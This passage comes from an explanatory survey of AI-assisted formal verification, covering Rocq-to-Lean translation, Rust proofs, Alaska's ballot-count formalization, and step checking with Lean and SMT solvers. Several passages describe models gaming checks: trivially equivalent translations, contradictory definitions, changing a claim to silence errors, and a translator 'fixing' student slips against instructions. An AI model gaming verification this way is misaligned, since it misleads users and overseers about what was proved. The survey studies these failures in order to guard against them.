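This definition is too weak for theorems. In Lean, any two true statements are equivalent because a proof of one can be converted into a proof of the other, so a model could translate a true theorem about a compiler as "1 = 1" and still satisfy the definition. rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. Under this requirement, "2 = 2" is not a valid translation of "1 = 1", because 2 does not correspond to 1.

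Rocq source can assume that the real numbers exist and have certain properties without defining them. A model might exploit this by defining the real numbers in Lean as an empty collection while keeping the assumption that they include 0 and 1. Any equivalence can be proved from that contradiction, so the grader also rejects translations that fill in such gaps inconsistently.

People made all these decisions when they designed rocq-dove, and nobody had to judge the 1,276 generated theorems one by one. But a mistake in the definition of equivalence could affect every translation. Readers have to trust Rocq's kernel, the generator, the import program and an extra axiom that reconciles how the two systems treat statements.

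The models translated and verified 1,237 statements, or 97 per cent, without human help. Of the other 39, the models couldn't do six, and the remaining 33 depended on those six. A person solved the six by hand in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Supplying earlier translations that had already passed was essential, because more than 90 per cent of the statements depend on at least one other. A model never succeeded when it had to translate more than nine dependencies at once.

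Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years of work, three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs, and claims a 350-fold speed-up on the proofs. The estimate is rough. In the earlier verification projects the company surveyed, the median team verified about 2,558 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, the book's 6,000 lines of Rocq would take about 2.3 years, and the 25,000 lines of Lean almost ten. But the 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the work of building rocq-dove and the agents. That work would count for less if the company reused them on many other projects. The company also acknowledges that the textbook was probably in the models' training data, although the equivalence proofs were a new task.

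### Cryptographic code in Rust

Most software isn't written in Rocq or Lean, so engineers need a version that a proof assistant can read before they can prove anything about it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification did this for eight pieces of cryptographic code. Most came from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which help one computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly, so they don't have to rerun it. Conventional tools translated the Rust into Lean, people wrote the specifications, and people and AI provers wrote the proofs.

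In one case, a library of formal definitions supplied the specification. Plonky3 repeatedly "folds" a polynomial f into one about half as long. Any polynomial can be written as f(x) = e(x²) + x·o(x²), where e collects the even powers and o the odd ones. Given a random number β, the folded polynomial has the value e(x²) + β·o(x²), and a program can calculate it from two values of f:

e(x²) = (f(x) + f(−x)) / 2 and o(x²) = (f(x) − f(−x)) / 2x

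Klaus and colleagues proved that, for inputs within stated limits, a Rust function called `fold_step` returns the value that the library's definition gives and none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. The team wrote `fold_step` as a simpler version of the mathematical core of `fold_matrix`, the function in Plonky3, because `fold_matrix` works with many kinds of numbers and uses Rust features that the translator can't handle. They describe the two as equivalent, but they can't prove that in Lean without a translation of the original. The proof therefore would not cover a bug that is only in `fold_matrix`.

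The trusted base also includes the tools that translate Rust into Lean, whereas lf-lean required a proof for every translation. The paper cites an independent analysis that found differences between Rust's behaviour and the output of one of these tools, Hax. The team therefore uses Hax only for simple functions, where they consider it reliable. The pipeline doesn't cover Rust code marked as unsafe, which bypasses some of the language's protections.

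AI provers did only a small part of the work that the paper documents in detail. One of them, Aleph, proved two theorems about a function that decides how far to fold in each round. Both theorems set upper limits on the result, so a function that always returned 0 would satisfy them. The paper's summary of proved results lists six theorems for this function, but four still have no proof, according to its main text. Klaus and colleagues found that provers handled routine case distinctions and simple arithmetic well. People still had to find loop invariants, choose the mathematical definitions and decide what to prove. Two theorems are a small sample, and general models did better on the verification benchmarks of 2026, but those benchmarks supplied the specifications.

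### When an old program or a standard is the specification

An existing program makes a good specification if users want its replacement to behave exactly the same way, as they usually do with a translation or an optimization. The existing program also needs an exact formal meaning in the proof assistant. Rocq source has one, so Theorem's models could prove equivalence. The C version of zlib would first need a formal account of C. Claude's Lean version was tested against zlib's test suite but not proved equivalent to the C code.

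A new program proved equivalent to an old one has the same errors. Suppose a payroll program wrongly rounds half a cent down. A replacement proved equivalent will also round it down. If a model corrects the rounding, the two programs can't be proved equivalent. The failed proof can draw attention to the difference, but someone has to decide whether the old rounding is a bug to fix or a behaviour that other systems depend on. If they fix it, the specification has to state the exception.

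A written standard is independent of any one program's mistakes, but it is in ordinary language and may be incomplete. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes writing a decompressor from the standard, without looking at other implementations or sample files, and finding cases that the standard leaves open. Anyone who formalizes the standard has to decide these cases, so two teams could decide them differently and each prove its own decompressor correct against its own formalization.

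Some standards also include worked examples, which can catch errors that a proof misses. ImperialViolet's decompressor was for Zstandard, a newer format than zlib's. It uses a table in which each row names a symbol, such as a letter, and a range of rows that may come next. The standard defines how to build the table and includes three sample tables. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the programmer's table-building function for every valid input: the table has the right size, each symbol has the right number of rows, every next row exists, and exactly one of each symbol's rows leads to any given next row.

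All four properties would still hold if someone shuffled the rows. A decoder with a shuffled table would misread real files even though its proof was valid. Comparing its output with the three sample tables would almost certainly expose the mistake.

Sometimes the standard itself is wrong. Donaldson worked with engineers at Google on SPIR-V, a standard language for programs that run on graphics processors. Its rules about loops and branches were ambiguous and in places contradicted their designers' intent. His group wrote a formal model of the rules and compared it with the text of the standard, several test suites, an official checking tool and the engineers' judgement. Each disagreement meant that at least one of these was wrong, and people had to work out which. They corrected some of the tests and the checking tool, and the standard has since adopted the group's simpler version of the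 rules.

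## Alaska's election count in Lean: does the formal statement say what was meant?

An election law can leave cases open, just as the DEFLATE standard does. In *Counting by the Book*, Horowitz (2026) translated Alaska's rules for counting ranked ballots into Lean, wrote a counting program and proved that the program follows the translation. The program identified the official winner in all 115 contests since 2022 that she examined. But it counted 75 ballot records differently from a second program that reproduces the state's published figures, because the law allows more than one reading. Lean's kernel can't determine which reading is right. That is a question of faithfulness, or whether a formal statement means the same as the ordinary-language claim it stands for.

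### Counting ranked ballots

Voters in Alaska rank the candidates instead of choosing one. A candidate with more than half of the first choices wins outright. Otherwise officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and move each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice still in the race. They repeat this until two candidates remain, and the one with more votes wins. A ballot that ranks nobody still in the race becomes inactive and no longer counts.

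Horowitz gives an example with seven ballots:

| Ballots | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | none |
| 2 | B | C |
| 2 | C | A |

Nobody has the four votes needed for a majority, and B and C tie for last place. If B is eliminated, B's two ballots move to C, who beats A four to three. If C is eliminated, C's ballots move to A, who beats B five to two. Alaska breaks such ties by lot, so the ballots alone don't determine the winner, and a correct program has to report both outcomes.

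### From statute to definitions

Horowitz first defined the statute's terms in Lean, such as ballot, skipped ranking and overvote (a ranking the voter gave to more than one candidate). She then used them to specify which candidates may be eliminated or elected in each round. Her main theorem is that, for every possible election, the program returns exactly the winners and orders of elimination that the specification permits. Nobody can prove that the specification matches the statute, so she kept it as close to the legal wording as Lean allows and published the two side by side.

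This definition determines which candidate may go out:

```lean
def Round.CanDefeat (r : Round) (d : Cand) : Prop :=
  3 ≤ r.continuing.length ∧ d ∈ r.continuing ∧
  ∀ d' ∈ r.continuing, r.votes d ≤ r.votes d'
```

The definition requires that at least three candidates remain, that d is one of them, and that none of them has fewer votes than d. Even this needed some interpretation, because the statute explains what happens to the votes "if the candidate with the fewest votes is defeated" but never states that this candidate must be the one defeated. Horowitz inferred the rule from a later clause about ties. That clause covers only ties between two last-place candidates, while her definition also allows ties among three or more.

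Horowitz also proved results about real elections. The 192,289 ballots in the August 2022 special election for the U.S. House contain only 691 different patterns of marks. She proved that counting the patterns gives the same result as counting the ballots one by one, and Lean's kernel then checked the complete count for every contest. The results still depend on the code that reads the state's published ballot records and on the records themselves, which leave out ballots that officials counted only by hand.

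Language models, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, helped write the proofs, along with some functions and theorem statements that Horowitz first described in ordinary language. She wrote or reviewed all the major definitions and theorem statements. The models also helped her find court decisions that might be relevant to the law, so they played a small part in interpreting it too.

### The 75 ballots

Alaska's counting software is proprietary, so Horowitz could not compare its code with the statute. She started from settings the state had published and varied the remaining rules one at a time. Only one of the combinations she tried reproduced every number in the 22 published round-by-round reports. Manuel Alvarez-Rivera had worked out in an earlier analysis how the software must treat repeated marks for one candidate.

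Two ballots from the November 2022 U.S. House election show where the readings differ. Bye was eliminated first and Begich second, leaving Palin and Peltola in the final round.

| Marks on the ballot | Horowitz's reading, final round | Rules that reproduce the official count |
|---|---|---|
| Begich 1st, 2nd and 3rd; Palin 4th | Vote for Palin | Inactive |
| Begich 1st; Bye and a write-in both 2nd; Palin 3rd; Peltola 4th | Vote for Palin | Inactive |

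A state regulation requires officials to count a repeated candidate at the highest ranking and "disregard the remaining rankings for that candidate". On the first ballot, this could mean treating the second and third rankings, where Begich is marked again, as blank. The ballot would then skip two rankings in a row, which makes it inactive under the statute. The regulation could also mean only that the extra marks can't count as votes, in which case those rankings aren't blank and the ballot moves to Palin. Repeated marks account for 72 of the 75 differences.

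The other three come from overvotes. Under the statute, an overvote makes a ballot inactive once it is "encountered at the highest ranking for a continuing candidate". By the time the second ballot transferred from Begich, neither Bye nor the write-in was still in the race, so Horowitz's reading skips that ranking. The official count apparently ignores every ranking from the first overvote down.

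The wording on overvotes supports Horowitz's reading, because the other reading makes the phrase after "encountered" pointless. Alaska's courts also prefer reasonable readings that preserve votes, and she proved that her rule counts every vote the stricter rule counts, and sometimes more. A state glossary describes the stricter rule but gives no legal basis for it.

The official count seems to treat a repeated mark as absent when checking for blanks but present when checking for overvotes. Horowitz could not establish whether this was deliberate. Treating the mark as absent in both checks, or as present in both, would never lose a vote and would sometimes add one, but she leaves open which of the two the regulation requires.

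The final margins under the two sets of rules differ by at most seven votes. One state House race in 2022 had a margin of exactly seven, though none of the 75 ballots was in that race. A similar detail did change a result in Oakland, California, where officials declared the wrong winner of a 2022 school board election because of how they had configured the software to handle one kind of mismarked ballot.

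### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

In Alaska the ambiguity was already in the law. A translator can also introduce an error into a perfectly clear claim, and the kernel may still accept a proof of the result. This theorem is true only because its assumption is impossible:

```lean
theorem landslide (votes : Nat) (h : votes < 0) : votes > 1000000 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero votes)
```

The theorem states that any candidate with fewer than zero votes has more than a million. No such candidate exists, so there is no counterexample, and the second line proves the theorem from the contradiction in its assumption. In real translations the contradiction is harder to see, because it may arise only when several assumptions and definitions combine.

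A condition can also be too weak, as it was for the sorting function that returned an empty list. If `CanDefeat` lacked its last line, it would permit the elimination of any remaining candidate. A program that eliminated candidates in alphabetical order would then produce only permitted winners, and a proof of this would be valid.

Sometimes a familiar word has an unfamiliar definition. Mathematicians normally accept that the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … has a sum. Mathlib's usual notion, `HasSum`, requires the terms to give the same sum in every order. These terms don't, so a theorem that assumes `HasSum` doesn't apply to this series. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports that one textbook exercise's translation into Lean was too narrow for this reason. Two of three human reviewers and both language-model judges had accepted it.

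A theorem may also omit a case. Even a flawless proof that a program correctly counts every ballot without an overvote would not cover the 9,535 Alaskan ballot records that contain one.

Other mistakes make the formal statement false, as in the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture. One of the textbook exercises is to prove that a matrix group, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. A model translated this without requiring the matrices to have inverses. Mathlib assigns 0 as the inverse of a matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail and might find the counterexample.

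### How often models mistranslate

Zhang and colleagues asked models to translate 227 statements, without proofs, from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean. A statement can have several good translations, so there was no answer key. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

The main system was an agent running on GPT-5.2 that could look up definitions and see Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2 per cent compiled, but only 57.7 per cent met the full criterion. Three people graded all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority of them judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. At least 23.8 per cent of all the agent's translations therefore compiled but were wrong. An expert also sampled 70 accepted translations and found 3 wrong.

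Access to Lean's error messages raised the compilation rate by 49 points on average, but the acceptance rate by only 27. An agent can remove an error message by changing the claim, and the kernel cannot detect that change.

The human reviewers often disagreed. One judged 22 of the 67 rejected translations faithful, another judged 18 faithful, and the third, who graded only 62, judged 8 faithful. They gave the matrix translation grades of 10, 5 and 2. On a slightly different set of 69 rejected translations, pairs of reviewers agreed 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs agreed more often on a random sample of another system's work, in 76 to 91 per cent of cases.

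Some disagreements were about what counts as stating a claim. One exercise was to prove that a certain map is an injective homomorphism. The Lean statement included only the claim that the map is injective, because the map's type already guaranteed that it was a homomorphism. One reviewer accepted this and two did not.

Others were plain oversights. Later checks in Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three wrong translations. Besides the one about series, a second omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which its claim is false. A third required a group to have the same structure as a multiplicative system that includes 0, which is impossible because 0 has no inverse.

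Newer models do much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94 and 96 per cent of the statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83 per cent from each. Two further rounds of review, by Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol, classed only 4 of the 54 rejected translations as real errors. The error rate has probably fallen a lot, but nobody rechecked the accepted translations, and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training, since they are public.

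This improvement makes a judge's objections less informative. Suppose a share e of the compiled translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a share f of the faithful ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. Then

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose f and m are both 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of translations are wrong, 79 per cent of the rejected ones are wrong, but if only 1 per cent of translations are wrong, that share falls to 8 per cent. A person checking the rejections would then see eleven false alarms for each real error, and may stop looking carefully.

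Even a perfect judge would need to know whether the user wanted a flawed statement repaired or translated literally. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of the 227 statements because they were false as written or lacked necessary context. One, about combining two topological spaces, fails if one of them is empty. Opus 5.5 added the missing condition, while GPT-6 Astra translated the statement literally. GPT-5.2 rejected the repaired version and gave the literal one full marks. A textbook's author would probably want the repair, but someone checking the textbook for mistakes would want the literal version.

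### Testing a formal statement

One way to find mistakes is to have two translators work separately and then try to prove that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues formed 183 pairs by matching 40 expert-confirmed translations with other accepted translations of the same statements. An automatic search proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 that were written differently. The search was limited, so it left the remaining 70 pairs undecided.

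Proofs that two translations are equivalent can settle some disputes between reviewers. In nine pairs, GPT-5.2 had accepted one newer model's translation and rejected the other's, although a Lean proof showed that the two were equivalent. It had given one pair of identical texts grades of 10 and 2. But equivalent translations can share a misreading. Any two true theorems are also trivially equivalent, so Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from. Theorem also had to exclude trivial equivalences for its textbook translation.

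Finding a difference between two readings of a rule can be more useful than proving them equivalent. Horowitz compared two readings of Alaska's rules, which turned a vague question about the word "disregard" into a list of specific ballots that a lawyer or election official can examine.

Known examples can also test a formal statement, if they are detailed enough. In Alaska, comparing only the winners would not have distinguished the two sets of rules, since both elected the same people. Comparing the vote totals for each round was far more sensitive. Changing only the treatment of repeated marks, so that they never left a ranking blank, made the totals stop matching 11 of the 22 reports. But past totals only show how the software behaved. To establish what the law requires, someone has to supply ballots whose correct treatment is not in dispute.

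An example of one candidate who meets every assumption of a theorem also proves that the assumptions don't contradict one another. `landslide` has no such example, because no number of votes meets its assumptions. This check takes little effort, and a model can do most of it.

A translator can also try to prove consequences that should follow from the statute. The statute describes inactive ballots as "no longer tabulated", so a ballot that becomes inactive should stay inactive. Horowitz proved that if a ballot ranks no remaining candidate or skips two rankings in a row, it will still meet one of those conditions in every later round. But a ballot can stop meeting the overvote condition. If Begich had been eliminated before Bye, the second ballot in the table above would have become inactive at the ranking shared by Bye and the write-in. Once Bye was eliminated too, that overvote would no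 longer be at the highest ranking for a continuing candidate, and a program that reassessed every ballot in each round would count the ballot again, as a vote for Palin. Her specification therefore removes inactive ballots permanently. This kind of check is powerful, but it finds only errors that conflict with a consequence somebody thought to test.

People who can't read Lean may prefer a translation back into ordinary language. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library in which models formalize research papers from economics and computer science. One model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. This can expose a missing condition, but it is less likely to reveal a faulty definition. If a library defines "convex" wrongly, the back-translation may still read "the function is convex".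 Garg also warns that the same kind of agent translates and judges, so their errors may overlap.

Back-translation gives the weakest evidence of these methods, because it ends with a reader comparing two fluent texts. It is useful mainly because it lets a paper's author take part in the check.

### Has the problem only been moved?

A sceptic could object that people still have to check a formal statement in place of the program or proof. In Garg's library, the share of each formalization that people have to read varies greatly by subject. Each paper has a separate file with the definitions and theorem statements that people should review. For a paper on dividing goods fairly, that file has 303 of the formalization's 80,496 lines, or less than half a per cent. For a paper on rating systems, it has 332 of 680 lines, so leaving out the proofs saves only about half the reading.

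The formal statement is much shorter than the proof when the argument is long and experts have already vetted the terms in the statement, as with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. It is not much shorter when the proofs are easy, or when the requirements are mostly separate rules and exceptions, as in much business software. A short file also may not be quick to check. One theorem in the rating paper states that a quantity is convex, using the library's own definition of convexity, which nobody has validated by hand. Garg also prints the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a method of choosing among uncertain options by drawing a random guess of each one's value and picking the option with the highest guess. He admits that he can't readily tell whether the definition is right.

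People can also easily put off reading the formal statements. By July 2026 the library had 24 fully or partly formalized papers, with 865 definitions and statements listed for human review. People had reviewed ten of these, all from the rating paper, and marked two as uncertain because they depended on unvetted library definitions. For the other papers, the only check on faithfulness was a model's judgement, which Garg thinks may not be enough for high-stakes uses.

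The objection therefore holds for much of this library as it stands, but it applies less to Alaska. Lawyers and officials who accept Horowitz's definitions can use them for every contest under the same law, without rereading the proofs or checking each new version of the program by hand. The work may also carry over to Maine, where the statute words its overvote rule similarly and the regulations are stricter. People still have to decide what "disregard" means, but they can now debate it in public, with the affected ballots in front of them, instead of leaving the choice to proprietary software.

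## Arguments in ordinary language: checking a model's reasoning step by step

Horowitz translated Alaska's counting rules once and could then use the translation for every contest. Most of the reasoning that language models produce can't be handled this way, because each answer to a question about mathematics, tax or a shop's returns policy is a new argument in ordinary language, with no formal version. A system that checks such an argument has to translate it as it arrives, usually one step at a time. Mathematics is the easiest place to start because its terms have exact meanings and Mathlib already defines many of them.

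### Labelling English proofs with Lean

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to train a model to judge English proofs without using Lean. The researchers gave Claude models about 17,800 theorem statements. For each one, a model wrote a proof in numbered English steps and paired every step with a line of Lean. The researchers hid Lean's response from the model so that it wouldn't fix its mistakes, which they wanted to collect. Lean checked the lines in order. Every step before the first failure was labelled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect".

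Lean can reject a line even though the English step is right. One proof used the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but Lean rejected the line because it cited the fact in a form that the installed version of Mathlib didn't accept. Lean also rejected a line in another proof, but there the mathematics was wrong. The model had to find, for every bound N, a number n above N with a certain property, and it proposed n = 1.

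A second model therefore classified each failure from its error message. If only the syntax was wrong, the model could patch the line once without changing the mathematics. Otherwise it assigned the failure to one of ten classes of error. Six are mathematical, such as an unjustified assumption or a missing case, and four concern the formal version, such as a misapplied library theorem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discarded every proof whose first failure was in one of those four. This left 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 were correct and 4,264 contained an error. Together they had 152,005 steps, all labelled without human annotators.

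Claude Opus 5 then judged samples of the flagged steps without seeing the labels. In the four discarded classes, it considered 77 to 93 per cent of the steps correct and justified, which supports discarding them. But it approved 13 of 30 steps in each of the two largest mathematical classes, so more than 40 per cent of those labels may be wrong. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. This difference is unsurprising, because a proof that Lean accepts is strong evidence for a claim, while a failed attempt is only weak evidence against it.

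The researchers used the labels to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. For a faulty proof, the reward was the share of correct steps the model labelled correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labelled incorrect, so the model usually got no reward if it gave every step the same label. For comparison, they trained a second copy on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in short mathematical solutions. They also tested four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol) without training them.

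| Test | Untrained | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean's labels | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs that the researchers kept out of training, and its score is the percentage of proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly. Other researchers made the other tests, which use different measures. Training on human labels gave a higher score only on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a model on the same proofs with labels from another language model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the Lean labels and how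 much from training on full proofs.

The practical gain is small on hard problems. When the trained model picked one of 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it chose a correct proof 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for a random choice. Its verdict is also only a prediction. A version with longer training accepted a proof that relied on a false algebraic identity, which Lean had rejected and all four commercial models had detected. Training on Lean's labels can reduce false acceptances, but the kernel's guarantee applies only when Lean checks the argument itself.

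### Running Lean on students' proofs

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, did run Lean on each argument. They built a system for an undergraduate linear algebra course at the University of California, Berkeley, in which students write proofs in their usual way and never have to read Lean. It works in four stages:

1. A model splits the proof into single claims and resolves ambiguous references, such as an "it" that could mean either of two matrices.
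2. A model writes each claim as a Lean statement without trying to prove it. Keeping the stages separate makes it less likely that the model will change a claim to one it can prove.
3. Another model tries to prove each statement. If it succeeds with all of them, it tries to combine them into a proof of the whole problem.
4. A model translates the Lean statements and any error messages back into ordinary mathematics, so that students can compare what they wrote with what Lean checked.

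Guo and colleagues analysed 23 sessions, in which students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of these fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it wrongly faulted more than a quarter of the correct proofs.

Most of these false alarms occurred because the system marks a step as unverified when its prover fails to find a proof. The prover was a fast model, chosen to keep waiting times short. It relied on a library of lemmas for the expected solutions and often failed on unusual but correct ones. Students also left out details that a human reader would supply, such as the dimensions of a matrix. LeanSide faulted only 40 (4 per cent) of the 1,020 correct claims that it had translated faithfully, but a proof had eight or nine claims on average. If each had an independent 4 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 29 per cent of correct proofs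 would receive at least one.

False acceptances were much rarer, and Guo and colleagues describe the rate for whole proofs as very low. Students made 117 wrong claims, and LeanSide translated 95 of them faithfully. It accepted one of the 95 because it had classified the claim as a repetition of a known fact, and it doesn't check such repetitions.

The other 22 wrong claims were mistranslated, which is a less visible risk. In 12 cases of mistranslation, a student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix before multiplying. The Lean statement wouldn't compile with the slip in it, so the translating model corrected it despite instructions to preserve mistakes. Lean could then verify a claim the student had not made, and the interface showed it in green. Students often found the slip by noticing that the translation differed from their own text. In three cases they did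 not notice a mistranslation, and their next revision made no progress.

Even a faithful translation may not test the student's argument. *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that the formal check must also target the same inference as the written step. One student using LeanSide learned from comments in the Lean code that a verified equation held only because both sides equaled 0, not for the reason the student had in mind.

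The students judged the translations well, agreeing with the experts on 87 per cent of the faithful ones and 83 per cent of the unfaithful ones. But they were checking their own arguments and knew what they had meant. Someone reading a model's argument has to work out the intended meaning from the text, so these figures probably overstate how well such a reader would do.

### Testing whether a conclusion follows

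Outside mathematics there is usually no library of agreed definitions, so a checker must be given the premises for each argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when all its premises are true. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Dafny uses, can test this by adding the denial of the conclusion to the premises and looking for a situation in which all of them are true. If none exists, the argument is valid.

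Suppose a shop refunds all unopened goods returned within 30 days. A customer returns an unopened kettle after 12 days, and a model answers that the shop will refund it. To check the answer, the solver adds the opposite claim, that the shop won't refund the kettle, to the rule and the facts. The rule requires a refund, so these statements contradict one another, which proves that the model's answer follows from the rule and the facts.

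Another customer asks about a kettle she has already used, and the model answers that the shop doesn't refund opened goods. This is the test in SMT-LIB, a standard language for such solvers:

```
(declare-const unopened Bool)
(declare-const within30 Bool)
(declare-const refunded Bool)
(assert (=> (and unopened within30) refunded))
(assert (not (=> (not unopened) (not refunded))))
(check-sat)
```

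The first three lines each introduce a claim about an item, which can be true or false. The fourth is the rule, with `=>` for "if … then". The fifth denies the model's answer by stating that the item is opened and the shop refunds it anyway. The solver reports that the rule and this denial can both be true. An opened kettle that the shop refunds doesn't break the rule, because the rule covers only unopened goods. The model's answer therefore doesn't follow.

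The rule doesn't contradict the answer either, since the shop could also refuse every opened kettle without breaking it. The answer follows only if the rule means that the shop refunds goods *only if* they are unopened and returned within 30 days. In SMT-LIB, that reading adds one line:

```
(assert (=> refunded (and unopened within30)))
```

A refunded item must now be unopened, which contradicts the denial. The extra line changes the result for two of these four answers:

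| Model's answer | Rule as written | With "only if" added |
|---|---|---|
| The shop refunds an unopened kettle returned after 12 days. | Follows | Follows |
| The shop does not refund an unopened kettle returned after 12 days. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The shop does not refund opened goods. | Neither | Follows |
| The shop refunds an unopened kettle returned after 40 days. | Neither | Contradicted |

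Many people would read "only if" into the rule without noticing, and a model translating the rule might do the same. The solver cannot determine which reading the shop intended, but the test shows that the answer depends on the reading.

### VeriCoT: finding the premises of each step

In the refund example the premise was given. A model's reasoning usually takes facts from several places and leaves some of them unstated. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a system that looks for the missing premises. It works on a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out on the way to an answer, and treats each step as follows:

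1. A language model translates the step into logic and adds new terms if it needs them. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT records the step as untranslatable.
2. Z3, an SMT solver that Lean's designer de Moura co-wrote in 2008, tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict the step. If they do, VeriCoT records a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the step follows from those statements. If it does, VeriCoT accepts it.
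4. If neither is the case, the language model proposes further premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT drops any that conflict with what it has accepted. If the step follows from the rest, it accepts them along with the step. Otherwise it records the step as ungrounded.

The reasoning passes only if VeriCoT accepts every step. A language model can then judge whether the added premises are acceptable.

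In one example from the paper, a boy called Charlie was born in 2005, and one step in the reasoning is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the model makes the step valid by adding the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would find a contradiction if the step had stated that Charlie is at most 15. By their own definitions, this is wrong. The step would be ungrounded, because the premise gives only an upper limit and an age of 10 would satisfy both statements. A contradiction needs another premise, that a person's age is at least the difference between the years minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. Readers supply that premise without thinking, so they can easily miss that nobody has stated it.

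Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| Questions | Answers correct | Reasoning passed | Correct among passed | Correct among failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

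On the logic puzzles, which state all their facts and rules, passing the check is good evidence that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions it is very weak evidence, because answers were correct almost as often when the reasoning failed the check. On the tax questions, a pass raises confidence somewhat, but 85 per cent of the reasoning failed, and most of the answers it led to were right. These figures are only an indirect measure of how well the check judges individual steps, since faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer. The most common reason for failure was an ungrounded step.

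Feng and colleagues also showed the model why its reasoning had failed and asked for a revision. The share of reasoning that passed rose to 60.1 per cent on the puzzles, 33.4 on biomedicine and 25.2 on tax. But accuracy changed little, falling by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rising by 0.6 on biomedicine and 1.4 on tax.

### Amazon's checks for company rules

Most of the VeriCoT team works at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which sells a related product called Automated Reasoning checks. A company supplies a document containing its rules, and the service checks a language model's answers against them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) gives the example of personnel policies that depend on an employee's location, performance and length of service. It says the checks identify both inaccuracies and unstated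 assumptions. The "only if" reading of the refund rule is an unstated assumption.

*VERAFI* (2025) says the product is based on research in which a language model translates a policy into SMT-LIB and pairs each formal rule with a version in ordinary language. This suits a company because the premises come from a policy that staff can review once, whereas VeriCoT has to find new premises for each answer.

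Staff can also test the translated policy before they rely on it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes a feature that writes test questions and answers from the company's document. Suppose the returns policy also states that the shop refunds all faulty goods. If the translation includes the "only if" reading, under which the shop refunds only unopened items, the two rules together imply that no faulty item has been opened. A test question about an opened, faulty kettle would expose the problem, and someone would then have to decide which rule takes priority. But questions based on the document may miss cases that the document leaves out.

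AWS claims "up to 99%" verification accuracy for its own product in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). "Up to" describes the best case. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate false acceptances from false alarms. If 99 of every 100 answers comply with the rules, a checker that accepts everything is 99 per cent accurate and catches no errors.

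### True premises, vague terms and probable conclusions

A valid argument can have a false premise. If a customer claims to have returned the kettle after 12 days and the shop's records show 41, a solver that works from the customer's statement will still confirm that a refund is due. VeriCoT's only protection against false premises is a check by another language model. In the experiments, that model rated 93.0 per cent of the commonsense premises acceptable on the biomedical questions but only 83.9 per cent on the tax questions. If an argument needed four such premises, each with an independent 84 per cent chance of being acceptable, all four would be acceptable only about half the time.

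A list of premises at least helps a human reviewer, who can look up the date of return instead of reading the whole argument. Finding what an argument depends on is often the harder part, and VeriCoT automates much of it. The reviewer still needs a reliable source for each fact.

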